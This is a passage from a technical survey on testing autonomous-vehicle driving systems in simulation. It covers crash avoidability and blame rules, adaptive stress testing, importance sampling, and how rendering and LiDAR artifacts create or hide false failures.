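The infeasible ratio measures how often the ego vehicle was outside the estimated feasible region. The ratio remained high even for FREA, but leaving the region means failing to keep a minimum distance, which doesn't always end in a crash.

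The low collision rate is intentional, since a competent driver should avoid crashing in a solvable scene. The scenes are useful only if weaker drivers crash more often. In a second test, FREA's adversary caused collisions in 4% of the expert's runs and 10% of those by PlanT, a learned planner. In ordinary traffic, the rates were 0% and 1%. The six-point difference between the two drivers when facing the adversary is real, but small as a basis for ranking them.

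Chen and colleagues report that the estimated region changes with the training settings, mainly because they had little data. They also found that FREA's adversaries tend to break traffic rules, so a scene can pass their avoidability test and still contain behaviour that few drivers would show.

### Who was to blame?

Even an avoidable collision may not be the ego vehicle's fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, use these rules to judge whether the ego vehicle responded properly once a situation became dangerous. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

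$$d = \left[v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + \rho a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2a_{max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a_{acc}$ during that time and must then brake at $a_{min}$ or harder. The front vehicle may brake at up to $a_{max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

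Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s behind a van moving at 2 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s and with 1, 5 and 7 m/s² for the three accelerations. The safe gap is 15.9 m. If the van enters the lane 12 m ahead and the ego vehicle waits one second before braking at 5 m/s², it hits the van and its response was improper. If the van enters 9 m ahead and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after half a second, it still hits the van, but its response was proper. The rules cover only the ego vehicle's response, so a court might still blame the van driver in both cases.

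In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare the tested system with a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated driving. They attribute a collision to the system if that driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. Engineers have turned the standard into several computer models, which differ mainly in how quickly and how hard the simulated driver brakes.

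The choice of reference driver model affects whether a crash counts as a failure. One model might react in half a second and brake at 7 m/s², while another takes a full second and brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the first needs 12.1 m to stop and the second needs 20 m. If the van blocks the lane 14 m ahead, a crash counts against the tested system under the first model but not under the second.

Xiao and colleagues trained an adversary, CARS, to cause collisions that a careful driver would have avoided. They used three models to judge its collisions on nuScenes scenes. The tested system was at fault in 88.7% of the collisions under a fuzzy-logic model, which brakes gradually harder as danger increases, in 79.7% under a Japanese model, and in 97.1% under an RSS model. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of the collisions and under none in 2.2%. For the other 24%, the result depended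 on the model.

The share also varies by road type. Under the fuzzy-logic model, it fell to 76.4% in highway scenes and 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reference driver who relies on braking has fewer ways to avoid a collision at a roundabout. Comparison with such a driver would also excuse every system that crashed in NeuroNCAP's frontal encounters, where a car can avoid a collision only by steering.

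STRIVE's collisions were rarely attributable to the tested car under any of the three models, although Rempe and colleagues found an escape path for most of the collisions they had generated. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different planners. But much of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since STRIVE's search for an escape path allows steering and uses the other vehicles' future motion, while a careful driver can only react to what has already happened.

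*AETHER* (Li et al.) uses a quicker rule, under which the ego vehicle is at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. This rule would clear a car that changed lanes directly in front of faster traffic and was then hit from behind. P3 may have caused its rear-end collision this way in the AdvSim scene with the reversing bus.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and colleagues doubt that any rule can determine blame. They describe a self-driving car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether the car drove correctly depends on how much danger it created for others and on what the rules cover. They propose asking how likely the dangerous event is, rather than who is to blame.

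### Finding the most likely crash

A worst-case search shows that a failure exists within the permitted changes, but it doesn't measure how often that failure would happen. AdvSim's 32.0% collision rate for P3 is the share of scenes in which the search ended with a colliding plan, not the chance that P3 will crash in such a scene. AdvSim limits how actors may move but doesn't model how often they move that way.

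Adaptive stress testing brings probability into the search. As Lee (2018) explains in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, engineers can't eliminate every failure in a setting as unpredictable as traffic, so they also need to know which failures are most likely. The method looks for the sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ by other road users that maximises

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

among all sequences that end in a failure, where $s_t$ is the state of the scene. If the van can cause a crash either through one swerve with a probability of 0.001 or through two careless moves with a probability of 0.1 each, the search prefers the careless moves, because $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

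*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. Each action carried a larger penalty the further it was from average pedestrian behaviour, which was assumed to be walking at a steady speed. A run without a collision carried a penalty of at least 10,000 points, so the search first had to cause a collision and could then look for one that involved more typical behaviour.

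The results differed greatly across three starting positions. In one, the pedestrian hardly had to do anything unusual, and the best sequence had a penalty of 1.7 points. The car was to blame because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road. In the other two, the best sequences had penalties of 62 and 52 points, and a pedestrian had to turn towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in both and say that these crashes don't show a designer how to improve the car.

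The most likely crash in a scene can be one that the car didn't cause. Corso and colleagues ran the same kind of search with two cars and two pedestrians, and all 25 failures it found involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. When they rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, its 25 failures included four in which the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely.

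In a separate test with one pedestrian, a collision counted only if the ego vehicle had broken the RSS rules beforehand. In most of the resulting crashes, the ego vehicle had responded improperly for more than a quarter of the simulated time. In one crash, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. In a typical crash without the RSS condition, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing vehicle.

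### Estimating how often it happens

Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely path to failure, but a system may fail in thousands of ways that are each unlikely. The total probability is

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

where $P_0$ describes ordinary traffic, $X$ is a scene drawn from it, $f$ measures safety and $\gamma$ is the danger threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues use the lowest time-to-collision in a run as $f$.

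The obvious way to estimate $p_\gamma$ is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the dangerous runs. For an event that happens once in 100,000 runs, getting within about 10% of the right answer takes around 10 million runs. Importance sampling needs fewer. It draws scenes from a different distribution $p_\theta$, in which danger is common, and corrects for this by weighting each dangerous run:

$$\hat{p}_\gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in D} w(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

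Here $N$ is the number of runs and $D$ is the set of dangerous ones. The weight $w$ is the scene's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the van pulls out in one of every 1,000 ordinary passes and swerves into the ego vehicle in one of every million. The ego vehicle crashes in a fifth of the pull-outs and in every swerve. A tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes the van do each of these things a quarter of the time:

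| Van's behaviour | Runs | Crashes | Weight of each crash | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 500 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Pulls out | 250 | 50 | 0.001 / 0.25 = 0.004 | 0.2 |
| Swerves | 250 | 250 | 0.000001 / 0.25 = 0.000004 | 0.001 |

The estimate is $0.201 / 1{,}000$, or about one crash in 5,000 passes. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 runs would probably have produced no crashes. The weights also help set priorities. Swerves account for five-sixths of the simulated crashes but only 0.5% of the estimated risk, so an engineer who went by crash counts would wrongly work on swerves first.

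O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of highway in California. They learned $P_0$ by training networks to imitate the human drivers in recorded traffic. To find a useful $p_\theta$, they repeatedly sampled scenes, picked the most dangerous and shifted the distribution towards them. In scenes from the final distribution, other vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it were 20% faster.

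For a driving system that used rendered camera images and LiDAR, importance sampling with 50,000 runs estimated that the time-to-collision fell to 0.22 seconds or less in 5.9 of every 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 1.8. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs gave an estimate of 11.3, with a standard error of 4.6. Importance sampling also needed 20,000 runs to learn its sampling distribution, which reduces its advantage but does not eliminate it. For a simpler system without camera images, learning took 500,000 runs. Ordinary sampling with the same total number of runs, including those used for learning, would probably have been more precise at the lowest threshold tested.

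These probabilities also depend on the traffic model. If real vans pull out twice as often as $P_0$ assumes, the estimate in the van example is about half what it should be. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their framework is most useful when the model is accurate, but note that the search can still find dangerous scenes when it isn't.

### What to do with unavoidable and unlikely crashes

Chen and colleagues discard unavoidable crashes because tests are meant to find situations in which the right action would have helped. Including these crashes also distorts comparisons, since a system can look worse only because its adversary left it no way to avoid a collision. An engineer who reviews 25 recordings of pedestrians bumping into a stopped car will also learn very little after the first.

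But a system can handle an unavoidable crash well or badly. Suppose a van blocks the lane 6 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the van at 6.3 m/s. If it reacts half a second late, it hits the van at 9.5 m/s, with more than twice the energy. A solvability filter would discard this scene, so the test wouldn't measure the difference. Human drivers brake to soften crashes they can't prevent. Stoler and colleagues mention this behaviour in the footage used for RCG, though they left out videos of unavoidable collisions when selecting examples.

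Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on the moment from which responses are counted. The ego vehicle in this example could not have avoided the crash once the van moved, but if it had been travelling at 6 m/s, it would have stopped in 3.6 m. A careful driver might have slowed down before passing a van with its engine running. RiskStage considers only responses that begin after the adversary starts moving, so it can't credit a system for slowing down earlier.

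Discarding unlikely scenes is risky for a different reason. Ordinary driving data contains little about how people behave just before a crash, so a traffic model trained on it may give a low probability to something that drivers really do. O'Kelly and colleagues also argue that their search can find dangerous scenes that methods based on blame would miss.

It makes sense to keep scenes with unavoidable or unlikely crashes but score the two kinds separately. Testers can judge unavoidable crashes by impact speed, as NeuroNCAP does, and weight unlikely ones by their estimated probability. Crashes in which the actor's motion was physically impossible are the easiest to leave out, since no real vehicle could move that way.

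## Can errors in the simulated sensor data cause the crash?

A crash can be possible, plausible, avoidable and the ego vehicle's fault, and still be a false failure if errors in the simulated sensor data caused it. Suppose the van pulls out 30 m ahead and the ego vehicle never brakes. If the renderer drew the van's unrecorded side as a grey smear, the driving system may not have recognised anything to brake for, even though the crash looks like its fault. Sensor artifacts can change what a system detects and where it plans to drive, and a 2026 experiment shows that how a simulator draws one vehicle can determine whether the ego vehicle crashes.

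### How an artifact becomes a driving error

Moving the van exposes the place where it stood. If it stayed parked throughout the log, no sensor recorded the kerb beneath it. *LiDARsim* reduces this problem by combining several drives past the same spot, but a reconstruction from a single log can only estimate the missing surface. The driving system may treat a hole in the simulated LiDAR data as open space and plan a path through it. Moving the van can also leave parts of it behind. If a wing mirror or part of the roof lay outside the van's labelled box, it stays at the kerb as part of the background. The detector may then report a second van there, and the car may steer away from it and towards the van that has just pulled out.

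When the van swings out across the lane, its unrecorded side may show gaps or stretched panels. A detector may then miss the van, or find it but misjudge its heading, so that the forecaster predicts a path along the kerb instead of across the lane. Mirroring the recorded side, as *LiDARsim* does, gives a plausible body shape but can't reproduce a door that is open on one side only.

A missing shadow can affect a detector's estimate of how far away a vehicle is. A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the detector may rely partly on where the vehicle appears to touch the road, which the shadow underneath helps to mark. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the renderer places the van 20 m ahead, with its tyres floating 10 cm too high. Without a shadow to reveal the gap, the bottom of the tyres lines up with a point on the road 21.4 m away. A system that relied on this cue alone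 would place the van 1.4 m too far away and brake too late. The van's old shadow may also remain at the kerb, because the reconstruction includes it in the road surface.

LiDAR has faults of its own. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, give the strength of a returning laser pulse as

$$P_r = \frac{P_t D_r^2\,\eta_{atm}\,\eta_{sys}\,\sigma}{4\pi R^4 \beta_t^2}$$

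where $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $D_r$ the width of the receiver's opening, $R$ the distance to the target and $\beta_t$ the width of the beam. The two $\eta$ terms cover losses in the air and in the sensor, and $\sigma$ depends on the target's material and angle. Doubling the distance cuts the returning power to a sixteenth. Below a certain strength the sensor records no point at all, so a distant van, a dark tyre or a panel at a shallow angle may leave few points or none. If the simulator drops too many, the van may disappear from the detector's output. If it drops too few, the van is easier to find than it should be.

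A pulse can also bounce off more than one surface and return as several echoes. In one highway scene, the simulator left out echoes that the real sensor had recorded near a truck. The object detector failed, and the system produced an unsafe plan. The simulator can also get intensity, the brightness of each return, wrong. A system that finds lane markings by their brightness could lose track of its lane if the simulator gave paint and asphalt similar values.

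The remaining artifacts appear when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. The reconstruction can place a blob of colour at the wrong distance, and the blob will still look correct from that path. From 2 m to the side, though, it appears to float over the road instead of lying on the wall where it belongs. If the car brakes or swerves to avoid it, the next images are rendered from a position even further from the recorded ones.

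Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how quickly this affects perception by shifting the rendered viewpoint sideways and comparing the detections with those from the original real images. They tested three camera-based detectors that they had already trained to tolerate rendering faults. For BEVFormer, the most robust of the three, agreement was 77.4% at the recorded position, 68.3% after a shift of 1 m and 59.5% after 2 m. A separate network that draws a map from the camera images made a more worrying error. With the viewpoint 2 m to the left, the car should have straddled the edge of the road, but the network still drew the edge to the left of the car, so a planner using that map would get no signal to steer back.

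Some of this loss may come from the unusual positions rather than from artifacts, because the networks might also have failed on real images taken there. Lindström and colleagues say the two causes are hard to separate.

### Changing only the vehicle model

In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined how much one vehicle's appearance matters in a closed-loop test. Their method takes a single image of a vehicle from a driving log and generates a complete 3D model, including the sides that no camera recorded. To do this, they took TRELLIS, an existing program that turns images into 3D objects, and trained it further on pictures of real vehicles. They align the new model with the vehicle's labelled box and LiDAR points, replace the original reconstruction with it, and add a flat dark patch underneath as a shadow.

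In each of nine scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, they kept a single vehicle and removed everything else that moved. The vehicle either cut in front of the ego vehicle, approached from the opposite direction, or stood still facing it. Each of these three behaviors had two settings, with different distances and speeds, which gives $9 \times 3 \times 2 = 54$ situations.

The planner GTRS-Dense received images from three forward-facing cameras and planned four seconds ahead. The car drove the first half-second of each plan before the simulator rendered new images, and each run lasted up to 16 seconds. The two vehicles counted as colliding when their bounding boxes overlapped. These boxes came from the log and stayed the same for every vehicle model, so a bulkier rendering couldn't produce extra collisions by itself.

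The table also covers a second reconstruction method, OmniRe, and a second vehicle generator, Asset Harvester. The last column gives the lowest predicted time-to-collision in a run, averaged over the 54 runs:

| Background | Vehicle model | Runs without a collision | Lowest time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | Reconstructed from the log | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.80 s |
| Street Gaussians | Generated by TRELLIS | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.12 s |
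| Street Gaussians | Generated by Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 (55.6%) | 2.07 s |
| Street Gaussians | Generated by RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) | 2.15 s |
| OmniRe | Reconstructed from the log | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 1.18 s |
| OmniRe | Generated by TRELLIS | 32 of 54 (59.3%) | 2.14 s |
| OmniRe | Generated by Asset Harvester | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.12 s |

The main comparison, between the first and fourth rows, is paired. Each of the 54 situations appears once with each vehicle model, with the same street, starting positions and planner, so neither model was tested on easier situations. The runs are also deterministic, so repeating one gives the same result. The car crashed 42 times with the vehicle reconstructed from the log and 20 times with the RECAST vehicle. In at least 22 situations, then, changing how the vehicle looked turned a crash into a safe run.

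The difference is 40.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25.9 to 55.6. To calculate the interval, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew nine scenes at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. They kept the six situations from each scene together rather than treating the 54 runs as independent. All six share one street and one vehicle model, and a single poor reconstruction can spoil them all. The interval accounts for chance in which scenes were picked, but not for how the result might change with another planner.

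The rest of the table suggests that completeness matters more than the details of RECAST. TRELLIS without the extra training had only one more crash than RECAST in 54 runs. Every generated model led to at least 30 safe runs on either background, while the two log reconstructions led to 12 and 19.

The experiment can't establish that the 22 extra crashes are false failures, because nobody recorded the same encounters with real cameras for comparison. Some of the 34 safe runs could also be wrong if the generated cars were cleaner and easier to recognise than real ones. Missing panels are still the more likely fault, since real cars aren't missing panels.

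The car avoided many more crashes with the RECAST vehicle than with the log reconstruction, yet the average share of its route that it covered rose only from 16.8% to 17.6%. The planner may have often stopped in front of the vehicle and stayed there. Also, with all other traffic removed, a sudden stop or swerve couldn't cause a second collision.

### A renderer that passed its test

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) came to a more favourable conclusion about rendered images in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Their method aims to get some of the benefits of closed-loop testing without rendering images during the test. The driving system first plans from a real recorded moment, then plans again from several images rendered in advance, which show the scene four seconds later from positions around the one the human driver reached. The positions closest to where the first plan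 would have taken the car count most towards the score.

To check the images, they used Latent TransFuser, a camera-only version of the TransFuser planner that KING attacked, which was trained only on real images. They tested it on the real images from the first stage, then on rendered images of the same moments, and then on rendered images from the shifted positions. The perception score measures how much the areas the planner marks as road, walkway or vehicle overlap with the correct ones. The planning score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

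| Images | Perception score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, shifted position four seconds later | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering lowered the perception score by 18% but the planning score by only 2%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the images keep the information most important for planning. At the shifted positions, the planning score fell much further, while the perception score hardly changed. They attribute the drop in the planning score mainly to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar positions.

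Their leaderboard partly supports this explanation. PDM-Closed is a planner that receives exact positions and no images, so rendering can't affect it. Its plans stayed on the drivable area in 98.8% of first-stage tests and 90.6% of second-stage tests, a fall of 8.2 points, so the second stage is evidently harder for reasons other than rendering. Latent TransFuser's figure fell by a similar 9.3 points, from 79.5% to 70.2%.

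But the share of plans that kept a safe time-to-collision fell by 19.5 points for Latent TransFuser and by only 6.9 points for PDM-Closed. Unfamiliar positions or badly rendered vehicles could explain the larger fall. The perception score might not reflect bad rendering of vehicles, because it averages over large areas of road and walkway, so one distorted car changes it very little.

Other tests of rendered images found losses of different sizes. Ljungbergh and colleagues also judged the loss small enough for planners' perception to keep working, but Li and colleagues, in *AETHER*, measured a much larger loss with the same simulator. Lindström and colleagues tested three camera-based detectors on 111 nuScenes scenes, using the renderer from NeuroNCAP. They chose the easiest viewpoints to render, which lie between the recorded frames used for the reconstruction. Average precision still fell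 by 24% for BEVFormer, 48% for PETR and 58% for FCOS3D. In poor renderings, BEVFormer missed even nearby cars.

Further training on rendered images raised PETR's precision on those images from 20.2% to 29.3%, but lowered its precision on real images from 38.6% to 35.1%. This fix is awkward for a safety test because the retrained system is not quite the same as the one on the road.

### Why both results can hold

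The pseudo-simulation result is an average over many moments, most of which don't depend on one badly recorded vehicle, whereas all of RECAST's situations do. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 ordinary scenes contain a vehicle that shows the camera an unrecorded side, and that the resulting artifact ruins the plan in half of them. Those ten bad plans lower the average score by one percentage point, so the renderer seems accurate. If a search alters all 1,000 scenes so that a vehicle swings out and shows its unrecorded side, the same artifact, at the same rate, ruins 500 plans.

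The studies also differ in viewpoint. Cao and colleagues compared real and rendered images from the recorded position, where the camera had captured the surfaces in view. They had no real images from the shifted positions, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. Zhao and colleagues moved the vehicle as well as the camera, which exposed the surfaces with the least data.

Closed-loop testing can also amplify a small error. Latent TransFuser made one plan from each set of images, so a slightly worse image could only make that plan slightly worse. In the RECAST runs, a late reaction to a distorted vehicle brought the car closer to it, so the next images showed more of the distortion. This could repeat up to 32 times in one run.

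Finally, the renderers weren't equally good. Cao and colleagues left out scenes with water drops or glare on the lens and removed poor reconstructions before the test. On a measure of visual difference from real images, where lower is better, their method scored 0.253 and Street Gaussians, which produced the 42 crashes, scored 0.354.

So a renderer that is adequate for ordinary driving along the recorded route can still fail to render a van turning across the lane accurately enough. Such maneuvers matter more in an altered log, and good scores on unaltered scenes are only weak evidence that the renderer handles them well.

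### How closely simulated LiDAR matches real LiDAR

A LiDAR simulator can produce average scores close to those from real data and still change which vehicles a detector finds. Manivasagam and colleagues took a detector trained on real sweeps and ran it on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. Under a strict standard for how closely a detection must fit the vehicle, its average precision was 75.2% on the real sweeps and 77.9% on the simulated ones. But the results agreed for only 86.5% of the labelled vehicles. The detector found each of the others, about one in seven, in one version and missed it in the other, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. Under a looser standard, agreement rose to 94.7%.

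The 2023 study *Towards Zero Domain Gap* measured how errors in simulated sensor data affect a driving system's plan. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues recorded twenty 20-second stretches of highway driving in California and rebuilt each one in simulation, with every vehicle in its recorded place. They ran a modular driving system on both versions and measured the distance between its two planned positions after five seconds. The system used the same type of planner as PLT in the AdvSim tests.

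To find out which faults mattered, they corrected the simulated sweeps one feature at a time by copying from the real ones. Detection agreement in the table runs from 0 to 1:

| Simulated LiDAR | Detection agreement | Distance between plans after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles frozen during each sweep | 0.49 | 4.62 m |
| Standard simulator, with moving vehicles | 0.77 | 3.22 m |
| Standard, without points the real sensor missed | 0.75 | 3.30 m |
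| Standard, with real multiple echoes added | 0.79 | 2.71 m |
| Standard, with distances corrected | 0.88 | 1.80 m |
| Standard, with distances corrected and missed points removed | 0.93 | 0.92 m |

The first row shows the effect of wrongly freezing vehicles during each LiDAR sweep. A spinning LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second per sweep, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 m in that time. The scan therefore stretches or squashes the car, depending on which way it is moving. When the simulator froze the vehicles, detection agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.49.

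A difference of 3.22 m is small compared with the 150 m that a car covers in five seconds at that speed, but it could change the outcome of a close encounter, such as one in which the ego vehicle stops 3 m short of the van. Multiple echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them brought the plans half a metre closer together. Average precision was again a poor guide to how closely the plans matched. When the researchers added both echoes and other stray points, the plans moved closer together even though the gap in average precision between real and simulated data grew from 0.047 to 0.056.

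Removing the points that the real sensor had missed didn't help until the distances were also right. Removing points at random helps even less. In *LiDARsim*, detectors trained on simulated sweeps reached 69.2% average precision on real data when the simulator kept every point and 69.4% when it dropped a random tenth of them. Dropping the points that a network predicted a real sensor would miss raised this to 71.6%. Training on real sweeps gave 75.2%. The location of the missing points is apparently what matters, since dark tyres and surfaces seen at shallow angles lose more points than a flat rear door.

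These corrections can't be made in an altered scene, because the log has no real sweep of the van in its new position to copy from. The 2023 tests were open-loop and left every vehicle where the log had it, so they don't measure how the errors grow once the ego vehicle or the van departs from the recording.

### Why searching makes false failures more common

A single test with a small risk of a false failure may be acceptable. A search repeats the test many times and keeps the worst result, which is a different matter. Suppose, with invented rates, that each candidate motion for the van has a 1% chance of causing a real failure and an independent 2% chance of causing a false one through an artifact. AdvSim tries 75 candidates per scene. If it chose them all at random, the chance of at least one false failure would be

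$$1 - 0.98^{75} \approx 0.78$$

The probability that a candidate looks like a failure, whether from a real failure, an artifact, or both, is $1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.0298$. The probability that an artifact is the only cause is $0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0198$. About two-thirds of the flagged candidates are therefore false ($0.0198 / 0.0298 \approx 0.66$).

The effect on the reported results is even larger. At these rates, the search would flag at least one candidate in about 90% of scenes, but it would have tried an actually dangerous one in only 53%. If the tester kept one flagged candidate per scene, chosen at random, about 60% of all scenes would have a false failure in the report, compared with 2% if the tester ran a single random test per scene.

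A guided search could do better or worse than this, because its score is just as high when the system misses a badly drawn van as when it misses a real hazard. If turning the van further exposes more of its unrecorded side and steadily worsens the system's plan, Bayesian optimisation will try more such motions. If the false-failure rate there is 20% and the real rate is still 1%, then 95% of the flagged candidates are false. If the search instead finds a region where the real rate is 20% and the false-failure rate is 2%, only 7% are false. The collision count alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

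The assumption of independence is also too simple. All 75 candidates for a scene use the same reconstruction, so false failures caused by artifacts probably cluster in certain scenes. One scene may have a van with half its side missing and produce many false failures, while another produces none. The chance that a given scene contains a false failure would then be lower than 0.78, even if the total number stayed the same, and the tester could remove most of the false failures by repairing or discarding a few bad scenes. Real and false failures may also occur together, because a van that cuts in sharply is hard to avoid and shows the camera a side that the log never recorded.

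### When simulation hides a real failure

Artifacts can also make a scene too easy for a detector. In *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023) used recordings of autonomous race cars in Las Vegas. They recreated the same runs in a simulator, with every car in its recorded position, and trained detectors on each version. A detector trained on real data reached an average precision of 52.0% on real sweeps and 62.5% on simulated ones. It did better on the simulated sweeps because the cars in them had cleaner outlines and more points, with an average of 251 per car compared with 219 in reality.

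The gap between real and simulated data widened with distance. When trained and tested on real data, the detector's precision fell from 90.4% within 33 m to 16.3% beyond 67 m. When trained and tested on simulated data, it fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. Part of the real-world loss came from the labels, whose positions relied on GPS data that weren't synchronised with the LiDAR, so the labelled box was visibly out of place in some frames. But distant real cars were also hard to distinguish from noise, unlike the simulated ones.

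Training on the simulated data lowered precision on real sweeps from 52.0% to 38.2%. Adding random errors of about 2 cm to the simulated distances raised it to 41.6%, but dropping a random fifth of the points did not help. Huch and colleagues left intensity out of all these tests because they had not validated the simulated intensity values.

Overly clean simulated data can make a safety test miss real failures. The system might detect a simulated van at 80 m and brake in time, when it would have detected the real one much later. In the invented example, 75 random candidates have a 53% chance of including at least one real failure. If overly clean data hide 30% of those failures, the chance of finding one falls to 41%. An engineer reviewing the flagged scenes may recognise a false failure because the simulated van looks broken, but won't see the hidden failures, because the search scores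 them as safe and doesn't flag them.

Leaving out difficult recordings also hides failures. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain because the renderers available in 2024 couldn't reproduce lens flare or spray. Without those conditions in the reconstructed scenes, a search can't find failures such as not detecting a van in the spray from a passing truck, no matter how many motions are tested.

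## How can a simulator error be told apart from a driving error?

An engineer who finds a collision in simulation usually has no real recording of the same encounter to compare it with, so they have to change one part of the simulation at a time and check whether the ego vehicle still crashes. *AETHER* (Li et al.) does this for hundreds of runs at once. It swaps replayed traffic for reactive traffic and marks the moments when the ego vehicle has strayed too far from the log for the rendered images to be reliable.

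### Collisions that come from log replay

Li and colleagues ran four planners on 55 scenes reconstructed from nuScenes, with three slightly different starts per scene. Each run lasted up to 12 seconds, and the planner produced a new plan every quarter of a second. They ran each case once with log replay and once with reactive traffic, which gave 656 usable pairs. With reactive traffic, a vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model and later catches up with its recorded timing.

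| Traffic | Collisions not the ego vehicle's fault | Collisions that were its fault |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 195 | 113 |
| Reactive | 9 | 139 |

Under replay, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle. In one typical run, UniAD drove more slowly than the human had. The car behind kept its recorded speed and ran into it under replay, but braked when traffic was reactive.

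A rear-end collision under log replay is therefore probably a false failure. Testers still use log replay, for example in the driving challenge that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes.

The paper's abstract also describes replay as under-counting the collisions that the ego vehicle causes. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise from 113 to 139 is a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10. The reactive version also adds up to six vehicles when traffic near the ego vehicle thins out, so the ego vehicle has more vehicles it could hit.

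Reactive traffic may hide some real collisions too. The simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle without delay and never look away from the road. Li and colleagues didn't compare them with real drivers, so some of the 186 collisions that disappeared might still happen to a car that drives unexpectedly slowly in fast traffic.

### How far from the log the images can be trusted

To decide where the images stop being reliable, Li and colleagues use the planner's own detector. They render the scene from positions to the side of the recorded path and calculate how much of the detector's precision remains:

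$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{AP(\delta)}{AP(0)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the sideways distance from the log, and $AP$ is the average precision for vehicles and pedestrians. The trusted radius is the largest distance up to which the ratio never falls below 0.9:

$$\delta^* = \sup\{\delta : \rho(\delta') \ge 0.9 \ \text{for all}\ \delta' \le \delta\}$$

A step counts as trusted if the ego vehicle is within a set radius of its recorded position and its heading is within 10° of the recorded one. The radius for VAD is 2 m, because its average precision was 0.170 on the log, 0.163 (96% of that) at 2 m and 0.149 (88%) at 3 m. The radius for UniAD is 3 m, because it kept at least 94% of its precision out to that distance.

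These radii depend on a restoration network that cleans up each image before the planner receives it. The network learned from pairs of images, each matching a render from a deliberately unfinished reconstruction with the real camera image. With an older restoration network, UniAD's ratio was already down to 69% at 0.5 to 1 m from the log.

The collisions in this table come from the runs with reactive traffic:

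| Planner | Trusted radius | Trusted steps | At-fault collisions | Share of those in a trusted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 3 m | 87% | 29 | 76% |
| VAD | 2 m | 82% | 46 | 51% |
| TransFuser | 3 m (UniAD's) | 82% | 32 | 79% |
| GaussianFusion | 3 m (UniAD's) | 61% | 32 | 59% |
| All | – | 78% | 139 | 64% |

Li and colleagues attribute 64% of the collisions, about 89, to the planners and report the other 50 separately. At-fault collisions were roughly twice as common per step outside the trusted region as inside it. Bad images may have caused some of the collisions outside it, but a car that is already driving badly is also more likely to have left the recorded path.

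They also measured how much the restoration network affects run outcomes. On 20 scenes, removing it changed whether a collision occurred in 10% of UniAD runs and 15% of TransFuser runs. Repeating the runs unchanged gave a different outcome in 5% and 6% of them, respectively. Restoration therefore seems to matter, but about half of the changes for UniAD could be due to chance. Replacing the traffic with just three vehicles changed about half of all outcomes, so the choice of traffic can matter much more than image quality.

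*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simpler cut-off used in the AlpaSim simulator, where a collision counts only if the ego vehicle is within 4 m of its recorded path. This limit is wider than either radius measured for AETHER, and it excludes any crash that follows a wide swerve, even if the swerve was the driving system's mistake.

### What "trusted" leaves out

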